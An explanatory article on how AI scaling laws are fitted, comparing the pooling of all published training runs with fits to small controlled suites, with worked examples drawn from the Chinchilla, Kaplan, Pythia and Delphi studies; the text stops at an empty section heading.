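# Fitting AI scaling laws to all published runs or to curated subsets

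## What is fitted, and what counts as a data point

A scaling law is an equation that predicts an AI model's performance from its size, the amount of training data, or the computation used to train it. Researchers train a number of small models, record how well each performs, and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to estimate how well a larger model would perform before anyone pays to train it. Developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once, so they rely heavily on these fits to choose the model's size and data. A related curve, the capability trend, plots the scores of successive models against time, and forecasters extend it to estimate what later systems will be able to do.

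Both curves depend on which data go into them. Some researchers pool every published run, while others keep only a few dozen runs that one team trained under matched conditions.

### The loss equation

A training run is one training of one model. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Three quantities describe the scale of a run: the number of parameters N, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model; the number of training tokens D; and the compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

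Training compute C, parameter count N and the number of training tokens D are related by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations, for a total of six. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the approximation with a detailed count for six model sizes between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%.

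The same team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to their losses:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The law is named after Chinchilla, the model the team then built using its predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the form arguably the most popular one for fitting scaling laws. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because no model could predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties fall as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later obtained different values from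 a reconstruction of the data.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the reported values, its size penalty is 0.083 and its data penalty is 0.163, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its penalties are 0.052 and 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.99. The two models used similar compute, and the smaller one's predicted loss is lower by less than 3%. Most of the loss is E, which scaling cannot reduce, so a 1% error in a measured loss is a much larger share of the part that scaling does affect.

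The equation also implies a best way to spend a given budget. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Substituting this into the loss and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and solving for N gives

N_opt = G · (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The optimal number of tokens grows as C^b, where b = α/(α+β), so a and b add up to one. A modest change in these exponents greatly changes the plan for a large training run. If α and β are equal, a budget 100 times larger should go into a model 10 times larger, trained on 10 times the data. Under the earlier scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, where a = 0.73, the same increase calls for a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times the data.

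### Three ways to estimate it

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. For Approach 1, they trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each size for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size. They then fitted a power law relating these model sizes to compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50.

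In Approach 2, the team trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOPs, giving smaller models more tokens so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. For each budget, the final losses plotted against the logarithm of model size form a U-shaped curve, called an IsoFLOP curve. The minimum of a parabola fitted to this curve estimates the best model size for that budget. The exponent, here 0.49, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, call this arguably the most widely adopted of the three approaches.

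In Approach 3 the team fitted the whole equation to all the final losses at once. A numerical search found the values of E, A, B, α and β that brought the predictions closest to those losses, which gave a = 0.46. Only Approach 3 recovers the full loss equation, including the irreducible loss.

The closest curve is usually defined as the one with the lowest total Huber loss, which measures the curve's error and is separate from the language model's own loss. For each run, let z be the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss is z²/2 if |z| is below a threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) if it is above, so it grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. This limits the influence of a few outlying runs. Under squared error, a run that lies 5% off the curve counts 25 times as much as a run that lies 1% off. With δ = 0.001, the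 value that Hoffmann and colleagues chose, it counts about five times as much. They found that with larger values of δ, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted the larger, held-out runs poorly.

Fitting with a Huber loss is already a mild form of selection, even when no run is removed, because it gives less weight to runs far from the fitted curve. In the Chinchilla data, the low-compute runs lay further from the curve than the others, so the fit in effect treated them as outliers.

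The criterion also does not always single out one curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of runs, fitted the five-parameter law by the standard procedure, then searched for other parameter values that matched the same runs at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread comes from imperfect numerical search, but on synthetic data they found large differences even among fits proven to be within 1% of the best possible score.

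### Three kinds of data

The 400 Chinchilla runs are a controlled suite, in which one team trained every model and varied only chosen factors such as size and number of tokens. Most of the data in scaling-law disputes is less controlled. Researchers also fit curves to published models from many developers, which differ in architecture, data and recipe, and to scores ordered by release date, with time rather than compute on the horizontal axis. For each kind of data, researchers have to decide which points to include.

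| Kind of data | What one point is | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled suite | The loss of one run, at the end or at a checkpoint | Range of sizes and of tokens per parameter; learning rates; checkpoints; which odd runs to drop; how to count N and C |
| Published models from many developers | A reported loss or benchmark score | Developers and model families; checkpoints; the text or benchmark used for scoring; whether to accept numbers read off a figure |
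| Scores ordered by release date | The score of one model, placed at its release | Benchmarks and tasks; all models or only record-setters; first and last date |

These choices affect the fitted law even in a controlled suite. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Among those that reported the number of data points per fit, it ranged from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Several teams had dropped their smallest models, their early checkpoints, or runs with too many parameters for their data. Li and colleagues then refitted laws to three sets of runs, varying one choice at a time. The range of tokens per parameter in the runs they kept largely determined the ratio that the fitted law gave as optimal. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimum was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOPs. When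 they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22.

Published models are more varied, but their data also contain more irregularities. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) covers 485 pretrained models from more than 40 families, the largest public collection of this sort at the time of its release. It includes losses at 1.9 million training steps, some of them copied by hand from figures in papers. One entry, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, exists in two versions because its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, and the losses of the two versions differ by 40%. The choice of checkpoints also affects the fit. For some families, including Pythia and OPT, the error in predicting the largest model's loss exceeded 15% when Choshen and colleagues used whole training histories, and fell to between 4% and 10% when they left out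 the first 10 billion tokens of each run. Published losses also may not be on the same scale, because developers split text into tokens in different ways and measure loss on different texts.

A fit of scores against release date leaves out the resource variables. Later models typically differ from earlier ones in compute, data, algorithms and the tools around them, and the date stands in for all of these. The analyst can't change one factor and hold the rest fixed, as they could by repeating a training run. They still choose the benchmark, the set of models and the period, and each choice can change the slope.

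### Noise and bias

A fitted curve can be wrong because of noise or bias, and the dispute over which runs to include is largely about which does more harm. Noise is error that varies from run to run with no pattern. For example, retraining the same model from different random starting values gives a slightly different loss. Choshen and colleagues cite reported variation of up to 3.5% between such restarts, and they take an error of about 4% as the best anyone should expect from a scaling law. Bias is error that runs share or that changes systematically with scale.

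Adding runs reduces the effect of noise on the fitted slope. For a straight line fitted by least squares to n independent points, the standard error of the slope is σ/(s√n), where σ is the noise in each point and s is the spread of the points along the horizontal axis. Suppose one team trains five models, at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, with 1% noise in each loss. The spread s is 1.41 factors of ten, so the standard error is 0.01/(1.41 × 2.24), or about 0.3% of the loss per tenfold increase in compute. Now suppose someone else gathers 125 published runs with 5% noise, 25 at each of the same five budgets. The standard error is 0.05/(1.41 × 11.2), which is also about 0.3%. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the noise, so five times the noise requires 25 times the runs.

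The example favors the small suite by giving both datasets the same spread of scales, whereas a public collection may reach much larger models. Only 13 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed involved training models beyond 2 billion parameters. Doubling the spread halves the standard error, as would quadrupling the number of runs. The example also favors the large collection, because the formula assumes independent errors. Whatever was odd about a run is likely to affect all its checkpoints, so 125 checkpoints from five runs shouldn't be counted as 125 independent runs.

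Bias does not follow the square-root rule at all. Suppose that the larger models among the 125 published runs are also the newer ones, with cleaner data and better tuning, and that this lowers their loss by an extra 1% for every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted slope now credits scale with 1% per tenfold that really belongs to the recipe. Collecting 12,500 such runs would cut the standard error from 0.3% to 0.03% and leave the 1% where it was. In symbols, the expected squared error of the slope is bias² + σ²/(ns²), and n appears only in the second term. The five clean runs, if they really are free of bias, would beat the 12,500 by a factor of about three in typical error. The larger fit would also look far more certain, since its narrow error bars take no account of the bias. (A bias that is the same at every scale does less damage here. It moves the whole line up or down and leaves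 the slope alone.)

The fitting method can also introduce bias. Czech and colleagues applied Approach 2 to noiseless losses generated from the published Chinchilla equation. It recovered the exponent, but the intercept of the fitted line was off by 4.1% when model sizes ran from a sixteenth of the optimum to sixteen times the optimum. Approach 2 fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve, but the true curve is not a parabola and is lopsided unless α equals β. The lowest point of the fitted parabola therefore sits slightly to one side of the true optimum, by the same amount at every budget. Structural misfit, which is error from the wrong form of equation, is also a bias, and finding it takes separate tests.

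A controlled suite can still be biased. The standard example is the gap between Kaplan's a = 0.73 and the 0.50 of Hoffmann and colleagues. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for all its models, regardless of training length. (The learning rate is the size of the adjustment at each step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run.) According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a loss measured partway through such a schedule is higher than a run planned for that length would have reached. This made training on less data look worse than it is and helped to push the fitted exponent up. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets and traced the gap to three other practices: how Kaplan's team counted the compute of the model's last layer, how long it took to raise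 the learning rate at the start of a run, and whether it tuned the optimizer separately for each scale. Both explanations concern practices that ran through the whole suite, so more runs of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Runs from a dozen teams with different practices might have, since errors that differ from team to team behave more like noise.

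## The case for fitting every published run

Defenders of the pooled fit can accept that published training runs are messy but argue that selecting among them does more harm. Different teams' errors partly cancel. A wide collection also covers more combinations of size, data and recipe than any single team has tried, so it can constrain parameters that a narrow suite leaves undetermined. An analyst who selects runs may unintentionally drop those that contradict the expected answer. Many forecasts also concern the next large model from any developer, which one laboratory's recipe can't represent.

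### More runs from one family

The evidence that more runs help comes mainly from Choshen and colleagues, who used their collection of 485 models to fit over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family with at least three models, they set aside the models with the most parameters, fitted the Chinchilla equation to the smaller ones by least squares, and used the fit to predict the losses of the models they had set aside. They measured the error as |L − L̂|/L, where L is the observed loss and L̂ is the predicted loss. Because a large model's loss fluctuates during training, they averaged this error over several of its later checkpoints.

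The best error they typically obtained was about 4%, little more than the variation between restarts of the same model. Among published comparisons of two training methods, they found no widely adopted change that rested on a difference below 4%. A law with a larger error can still be useful, since assuming that the large model will do no better than the smaller ones gave an average error of 18%. But an error of 4% is too large for some questions. For example, the predicted losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differ by less than 3%, so an analyst could trust such a law to rank them only if it erred in the same direction on both. This measure of error ignores direction.

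Choshen and colleagues found that fitting whole training histories, not only the ends of runs, substantially reduced the error. Researchers had usually avoided this because of the learning-rate bias that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed for Kaplan's exponent. In the model families they studied, Choshen and colleagues found that the extra data outweighed that bias, provided that the fit left out roughly the first tenth of training, when the loss often spikes. On two other sets of runs, Li and colleagues found that including checkpoints sometimes made their fits more stable, but the gain depended on other choices in the procedure. Choshen and colleagues were predicting a loss, while Li and colleagues were comparing estimates of the best model size, where the learning-rate bias is more dangerous.

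Fitting more models also helped, even when they were small. Training one 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as training eight 1-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens each. The larger model is closer in size to the target, which generally improves the prediction, but Choshen and colleagues found this effect neither strong nor consistent. For GPT-3, Gopher and OPT (a family from Meta), the four smallest models were enough to bring the error below 10%. Pythia's smallest models predicted poorly, but its other models gave reliable predictions for a model 34 times larger. Chance variation in a single large model can also distort the fit, and adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model made the forecast worse. The team considers five models a safe number.

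They also recommend training five different sizes over repeating one size five times. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) instead trained every model five times and averaged the predictions. If the noise is independent from run to run, averaging cuts it by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but takes five times the compute. Training five sizes averages out the noise in the fitted slope in much the same way, and can also widen the range of scales.

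The Pythia example is a problem for keeping every run, because it shows that one bad model can spoil a fit. Choshen and colleagues tried to find and remove such models by cross-validation. They left out each model size in turn, predicted it from the others, and flagged the size that was predicted least accurately. In 58% of cases, removing the flagged size gave a worse forecast of the real target than removing any other size. A model that is hard to predict from the rest may carry information the rest lack. So without outside information about how the runs went, an analyst has no reliable way to identify a bad one.

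However, almost all of these fits stay within one family. They support using every run in a family, but provide much less evidence about fitting one curve to 40 families.

### How much one team's result depends on the team

A suite from one team has a further weakness, which more runs by the same team can't reveal. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, measured it by giving one protocol to 127 members of a graduate course. Each worked independently on three of 18 datasets of the kind a spreadsheet holds, such as loan or housing records. They trained up to six types of classical model, including random forests and linear regression, on between 1% and 100% of the training rows. To each set of results they fitted

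error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c,

where n is the number of training rows, b is the scaling exponent and c is the error that remains with unlimited data. The exercise produced 11,536 training runs and 1,648 fitted curves.

The protocol fixed the random seed, so participants who made the same choices should have obtained identical numbers. Their exponents differed in 58 of the 71 combinations of dataset and model that at least five people had tried. On average, the standard deviation of b across participants was 14.4% of its mean. Ding attributes the spread to steps that the protocol left open, such as how to encode categories or fill in missing values.

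That average comes from a skewed distribution. The spread was below 5% in just over half of the combinations. In ten of them it was 30% or more, which Ding considers more consistent with programming errors than with legitimate differences of interpretation. A reader of a single study cannot tell which group it belongs to, so the average fairly summarizes the reader's uncertainty even though it isn't a typical value.

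A single team's error bars don't include the error that comes from its own habits. Suppose the team's fitted exponent equals the true exponent plus two errors, one from noise in its runs, with standard deviation σ, and one from its habits, with standard deviation τ. The team can estimate σ from its runs and shrink it by training more models, but it can't estimate τ from them because its habits are the same in every run. Averaging over m independent teams gives a variance of (τ² + σ²)/m, so both errors shrink. If τ is 14% of the exponent and σ is negligible, one team is typically off by 14% and the average of 25 teams by about 3%. In the course data, too, the pooled curves were tighter than any one participant's.

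The effect on a training plan could be considerable. If the published Chinchilla value α = 0.34 had an uncertainty of 14%, it could plausibly be 0.29 or 0.39. With β held at 0.28, the optimal model for a compute budget 100 times larger would then be about 7 to 10 times larger.

Language-model exponents may be more or less uncertain than that. The course datasets were small, with between 303 and 53,940 rows. One percent of the smallest training set is two or three rows, so a single choice about missing values can change the error a great deal, and each curve had only seven points. Experienced teams presumably also catch more of their bugs. On the other hand, the participants shared a software library, model settings and a seed, whereas language-model developers use different text, tokenizers, optimizers and schedules. The gap between Kaplan's exponent and DeepMind's is far wider than 14%,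 and researchers have traced it to practices of this sort. The mechanism very likely carries over to language models, but I would not apply the same number to them.

 

Agreement between teams doesn't prove them right either. The protocol fixed the penalty strength for Lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty shrinks coefficients towards zero. On small samples, that setting shrank every coefficient to zero, so the error stayed flat as data grew, and only 24% of the Lasso curves fitted well. Every participant used the same setting, so pooling 127 results with this fault would not have corrected it.

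### Why breadth helps to identify the parameters

The argument from coverage rests on algebra more than on averaging. Suppose a team trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so that D = 20N. The Chinchilla equation becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(20^β · N^β).

If α and β are equal, the two penalties merge into a single term, (A + B/20^α)/N^α. Any values of A and B that leave the sum unchanged fit equally well, and more runs at the same ratio can't separate them. The published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, are close enough that the problem remains in practice. Runs at 5 or 500 tokens per parameter solve it because they change one penalty without changing the other. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) makes the same point.

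The range of scales matters for a similar reason. Over a narrow range, a curve with a high irreducible loss and a steep slope looks much like one with a lower irreducible loss and a gentler slope, and the two separate only beyond that range. Mlodozeniec and Frei give a synthetic example in which two curves that fit almost equally well differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the training range. They attribute such ambiguity partly to the design of the runs but leave open which features matter most.

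Including runs with varied training settings can also help. Li and colleagues trained models at several learning rates for each combination of model size and amount of data. Fitting all the runs, including the badly tuned ones, gave nearly the same law as fitting only those with the best learning rate for each combination. Fitting only the runs at one fixed learning rate gave a very different law. A fixed rate suits some model sizes better than others, so the quality of tuning varies with size and distorts the fit. However, their full set included good and bad learning rates at every scale, and published runs may not.

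A well-funded team can also design its own runs to cover a wide range, as DeepMind did by varying model size and training tokens separately. Published runs mainly add scale that most researchers can't afford and recipes that one team would not think to try.

### Borrowing from other families

Pooling across families is difficult because the families don't share a law. Choshen and colleagues found that all five parameters of the equation often differ dramatically from one family to the next. The differences do follow a pattern, since three combinations of the five parameters account for 99.49% of their variance, and ln A rises almost linearly with α. But some of this pattern follows from the algebra. If a family's runs fix the size penalty p at a typical model size N₀, then ln A = ln p + α ln N₀, so any error in α brings a matching error in A. This makes the near-linear relation weaker evidence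 of a common law than it appears to be.

A more direct test is to borrow parameters from a published fit and check the predictions. Model size doesn't change within a training run, so one run's checkpoints contain no information about the size penalty. Choshen and colleagues therefore took the penalty's parameters, A and α, from a fit published by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, and estimated the rest from one model in the new family. For OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, they used checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. Borrowing parameters this way would save a developer most of the cost of a scaling study.

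Predictions were much worse for OPT. For its 175-billion-parameter model, they were off by 37% when made from the 8.7-billion model, 25% from the 13-billion model and 15% from the 30-billion model. The size gap alone can't explain this, since going from 30 billion to 175 billion parameters is about a sixfold increase and the OLMo increase was sevenfold. The method also failed for T5-Pile, whose encoder-decoder architecture processes the input in one part of the network and produces the output in another. Borrowing seems to work when the new family resembles the old one, but a developer may not know beforehand whether it does.

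The course data show a similar pattern. Ding fitted one exponent, b, per type of model across all datasets, leaving a and c free for each dataset. For five of the six types, this explained at most 1.1 percentage points less of the variation than separate exponents did. Yet a standard statistical comparison favored separate exponents in every case, and the drop was just as small in simulated data with deliberately shuffled exponents, since the free values of a and c can absorb much of the error in b. Leaving out whole datasets gave better evidence. For four types of model, applying an exponent estimated on the other datasets to the omitted one led to a median drop of 0.7 to 3.5 points. An exponent estimated on other datasets can thus predict well without being the true one, at least within the range of the data.

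This supports pooling some parameters while letting others vary. Observational scaling laws, which are fitted to benchmark scores from many model families, use the same idea. It gives little support for fitting a single equation to every published run.

### Who decides what to leave out

An analyst who can exclude runs can influence the result. Six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to keep the smallest models or the runs on repeated data, give 64 possible datasets, and readers usually see the result from only one. The learning-rate experiment shows how an analyst can choose badly in good faith. Of the versions that Li and colleagues tried, the runs at a learning rate of 0.001 gave the lowest fitting error, while those at 0.004 gave the law closest to Chinchilla's. An analyst could have had a respectable reason to pick the first subset for its clean fit or the second to confirm the published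 law, but the properly tuned runs supported neither choice.

Readers can seldom check such decisions. Of the 51 papers surveyed by Li and colleagues, only 19 came with analysis code and 17 with the scores or checkpoints behind the fit. Most did not report any meaningful test of the fitted law. Fitting every run leaves the analyst fewer of these choices, which has some value even if the resulting curve is noisier.

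But an analyst can write down the exclusion rule before fitting anything, and base it on how a team made a run instead of on the run's loss. For instance, anyone could justify dropping the older version of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model because of its inconsistent code alone. The outliers that Muennighoff and colleagues removed are a harder case. These runs had too many parameters or too many passes over the data, which someone could give as a reason in advance, but they also stood out because they performed badly.

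Choshen and colleagues chose their rule of discarding the first 10 billion tokens after comparing cutoffs on their own collection, so the improvement they report there is partly a result of that search. For someone who applies the same cutoff to a new model family, the rule is fixed in advance. Teams can also commit to forecasts in advance. According to the link listing backlist, the Marin team registered a predicted loss for a run of 10^23 FLOPs before launch, and the actual loss was lower than predicted.

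Setting exclusion rules before fitting addresses the objection that dropping runs is always suspect, but it doesn't guarantee a good subset. A limit on tokens per parameter can still bias the fitted optimum in one direction, even if the analyst announced the limit beforehand and followed it. Keeping every published run also involves judgment. Choshen and colleagues had to decide which model families to collect and whether to accept losses copied from figures, and they concentrated on families whose largest model exceeded 3 billion parameters. Developers have also already chosen which runs to publish, and failed runs are presumably the least likely to appear.

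### Forecasts about the whole industry

Which runs to fit also depends on whose models are being forecast. A developer planning its next model wants to know how its own recipe scales, and data from other recipes may only mislead it. But a government that wants to know what a given amount of compute will produce, whichever developer uses it, has to allow for differences between developers.

If the exponents of m developers vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ, and run noise is negligible, the earlier formula gives a variance of τ²(1 + 1/m) for the error in predicting the next developer's exponent. The 1/m comes from uncertainty about the mean, and the 1 from the new developer's own deviation. With τ at 14% and 25 developers, the typical error is 14.3%, and adding developers will never bring it below 14%. But fitting many developers' runs provides an estimate of τ, which is needed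 to give the forecast a realistic error range and can't be obtained from one developer's suite, no matter how many models it contains.

This argument is sound for forecasts about a typical developer, but many forecasts concern the best model at a given date, whose developer is unlikely to be typical. The formula also assumes that differences between developers are unrelated to scale. If the largest published models also use the newest training methods, the pooled slope mixes the effect of scale with the effect of better methods. Pooled estimates of algorithmic progress have to separate the same two effects.

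## The case for fitting a few controlled runs

Published runs differ in training text, tokenizer, tuning and how their developers count parameters. These differences tend to correlate with scale, so a fit to published runs mixes their effects with the effect of scale, and adding more runs doesn't remove this bias. A controlled suite from one team has fewer runs, but if the team designed it well, only the chosen variables differ between them.

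### Two families and one line

Suppose family A scores 30, 35 and 40 on a benchmark at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs. Family B, trained later with a better recipe, scores 50, 55 and 60 at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOPs. Each family gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but a least-squares line through all six models rises 8 points. At 10^27 FLOPs, the pooled line predicts a score of 77, while family B's own line predicts 70.

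The extra 3 points per tenfold come from the recipe. At equal compute, family B scores 10 points higher than family A. Across the six models, the share that belongs to family B rises by 0.3 on average for each tenfold increase in compute, so the line picks up 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. When the families have the same slope,

pooled slope = slope within families + (gap between recipes) × (rise in the newer family's share per tenfold compute).

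If both teams had trained at the same three budgets, the last factor would be zero and the pooled slope would be 5, however large the gap. The pooled slope is biased because recipe and scale are correlated. Fitting a separate intercept for each family would also recover the slope of 5 here.

The usual measures of fit barely reveal the pooled line's error. The line accounts for 91% of the variance in the scores, and no model lies more than 5 points from it. But it predicts a score of 70 at about 10^26.1 FLOPs, whereas family B needs 10^27, 7.5 times as much.

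The bias can also go the other way. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to pack more text into each token, so each token is harder to predict and an equally good model has a higher loss per token. If larger models also have larger vocabularies, a pooled fit to their published losses will make scaling look less effective than it is.

### From Kaplan's exponent to Chinchilla's

Porian and colleagues measured how much such practices matter. They started with the practices of Kaplan's team and corrected them one at a time, refitting the exponent a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. They analyzed over 900 training runs on two datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. The models came in 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and compute budgets ranged from about 10^16 to 2.6×10^19 FLOPs.

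With Kaplan's practices, the exponent was 0.835 on RefinedWeb, compared with the 0.88 that Kaplan's team obtained directly from its runs. The more familiar 0.73 includes the team's later correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each parameter update.

| Practices | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute (RefinedWeb fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
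| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion parameters |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Decay dropped, optimizer tuned for each model size | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

The first correction was to count the compute used by a language model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team had left this layer out, which understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore looked much smaller than they were and seemed to use much less compute than they did, which steepened the line relating the best model size to compute. Counting the layer lowered the exponent by 0.13.

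The second was warmup, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.57 billion tokens. At small budgets, the best run would have ended before or soon after the end of warmup, so small models needed extra tokens to get through it. This lowered the best model size at small budgets and made that size appear to grow faster with compute. Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, and the exponent fell by another 0.10.

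They then tested Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, the mismatched learning-rate decay. Kaplan's schedule lowered the rate over 131 billion tokens, but the best run at each of these budgets used at most 10 billion. By then the rate had fallen by less than 1.5%, so it was nearly constant. Giving every run its own full decay lowered the exponent by only 0.03. Decay did reduce the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so it matters for forecasting loss even though it has little effect on the best model size.

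For their last correction, Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one further optimizer setting for each model size, keeping the learning rate constant after warmup. Kaplan's team had used batches of about 524,000 tokens for every model, which left the best small models with only a few hundred training steps. The tuning lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.497, almost exactly Chinchilla's value.

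On RefinedWeb, counting the last layer's compute accounts for 38% of the total fall in the exponent, and correcting the warmup and tuning the optimizer account for 31% each. These shares could depend on the order of the corrections, but tuning seems to matter about as much whether it comes first or last. When the team tuned the optimizer but kept Kaplan's compute count and warmup, the exponent was 0.717, a fall of 0.12. This exponent is close to Kaplan's corrected 0.73, which suggests that the last layer and warmup account for most of the gap between the two published laws.

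All three practices distorted small runs more than large ones. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. Runs in a public collection come from many teams that made these choices differently, often at different scales, and an analyst who has only the final losses can't correct for the effects.

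Kaplan's suite had these errors even though its runs were controlled, but the control made it possible for another team to trace them by rerunning the procedure and changing one step. Suites that use little compute are especially at risk, because they consist of small runs, which these practices distort most.

### What controlled suites have predicted

If a suite is well designed, its law should predict larger models made with the same recipe. In an early test, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They assumed that the two exponents in the Chinchilla equation are equal, which leaves four parameters to fit:

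L = E + (P·M^η + Q·M^(−η)) · C^(−η),

where M is the number of tokens per parameter, P and Q are constants, and η is half the shared exponent. Their standard fit used only five runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. The fifth run is essential, since the other four can't separate P from Q. From these runs they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Each took about 300 times as much compute as the fitting runs.

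Before those five runs, the team trained 435 small models and kept the ones with the lowest loss for their compute. It then dropped a group that did better than the general trend, probably because their batch sizes had given them more training steps. Finally, it picked four configurations that followed the trend of the remaining models and checked that a fit to those four predicted the results of models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. These trials used a different data mixture from the final experiments, but they mean that the later predictions were not entirely blind.

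The Delphi suite provides a stricter test. Will Held and the Marin Community, an open project, published it in May 2026. Its largest run is the one whose loss Marin forecast before launch. All its models share an architecture, a tokenizer and a mixture of training text. A formula sets each run's learning rate, halving it for every tenfold increase in tokens, all else equal. The formula is meant to prevent the kind of mistuning that affected Kaplan's small models.

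*Meta Models* (2026), a study of models that predict training outcomes, uses 81 of the 88 Delphi runs for fitting and holds out the other seven. The fitting runs used between 3×10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOPs. The held-out runs are three random seeds at 10^21 FLOPs, three at 10^22 and a single run at 10^23, which is 333 times the largest fitting budget. The 10^23 run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The registered forecast for that run came within 0.2% of its final loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one member of the suite.

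Over all seven held-out runs, the Delphi team's forecast had a mean error of 0.0182 nats, which would be 0.7% of a 2.5-nat loss. The Chinchilla equation, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, had a mean error of 0.149 nats, about eight times as large. Both forecasts came from the same controlled suite, so clean data alone can't explain the team's success. The equation and the way of fitting it also mattered. *Meta Models* reduced the error further, to 0.0093 nats, by training a general-purpose predictor on the Chinchilla fit's residuals. However, the outcomes were already known by then, and the predictor's error rose from 0.006 nats at 10^22 FLOPs to 0.032 at 10^23. The seven runs also covered only three compute budgets, so they provide only three tests of scale.

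Two other controlled suites gave similarly accurate predictions. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models at budgets of up to 3×10^18 FLOPs. For each combination of budget and model size, it kept only the run with the lowest loss across learning rates and random seeds. The law predicted the losses of five later models, which used up to 113 times as much compute, with a mean error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%. In *ArchSpace* (2026), which compares language-model architectures, laws held fixed after fitting predicted the losses of larger runs with a mean error of 0.33%.

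These errors are about a tenth of the 4% that Choshen and colleagues considered the best to expect from a scaling law, and are small enough to rank Chinchilla and Gopher reliably. But the comparison probably makes controlled suites look more accurate than they are, because teams have less reason to publish forecasts that failed. Also, with the published Chinchilla values, an error of 0.3% of the total loss is a little over 2% of the part that scaling can still reduce.

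A controlled suite can also fail to determine which curve to extend. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves that fit equally well implied very different compute requirements in four sets of runs, including Delphi. Across the four sets, the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value.

Porian and colleagues' tuned runs show the same ambiguity. The team fitted a curve to the best loss at each compute budget and compared it with a larger run at 8×10^19 FLOPs. Adding two more measurements from smaller budgets changed the estimated irreducible loss from 2.01 to 1.68. Both curves come fairly close to the larger run, but at Chinchilla's compute they predict losses of about 2.40 and 2.25.

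### How training text changes the law

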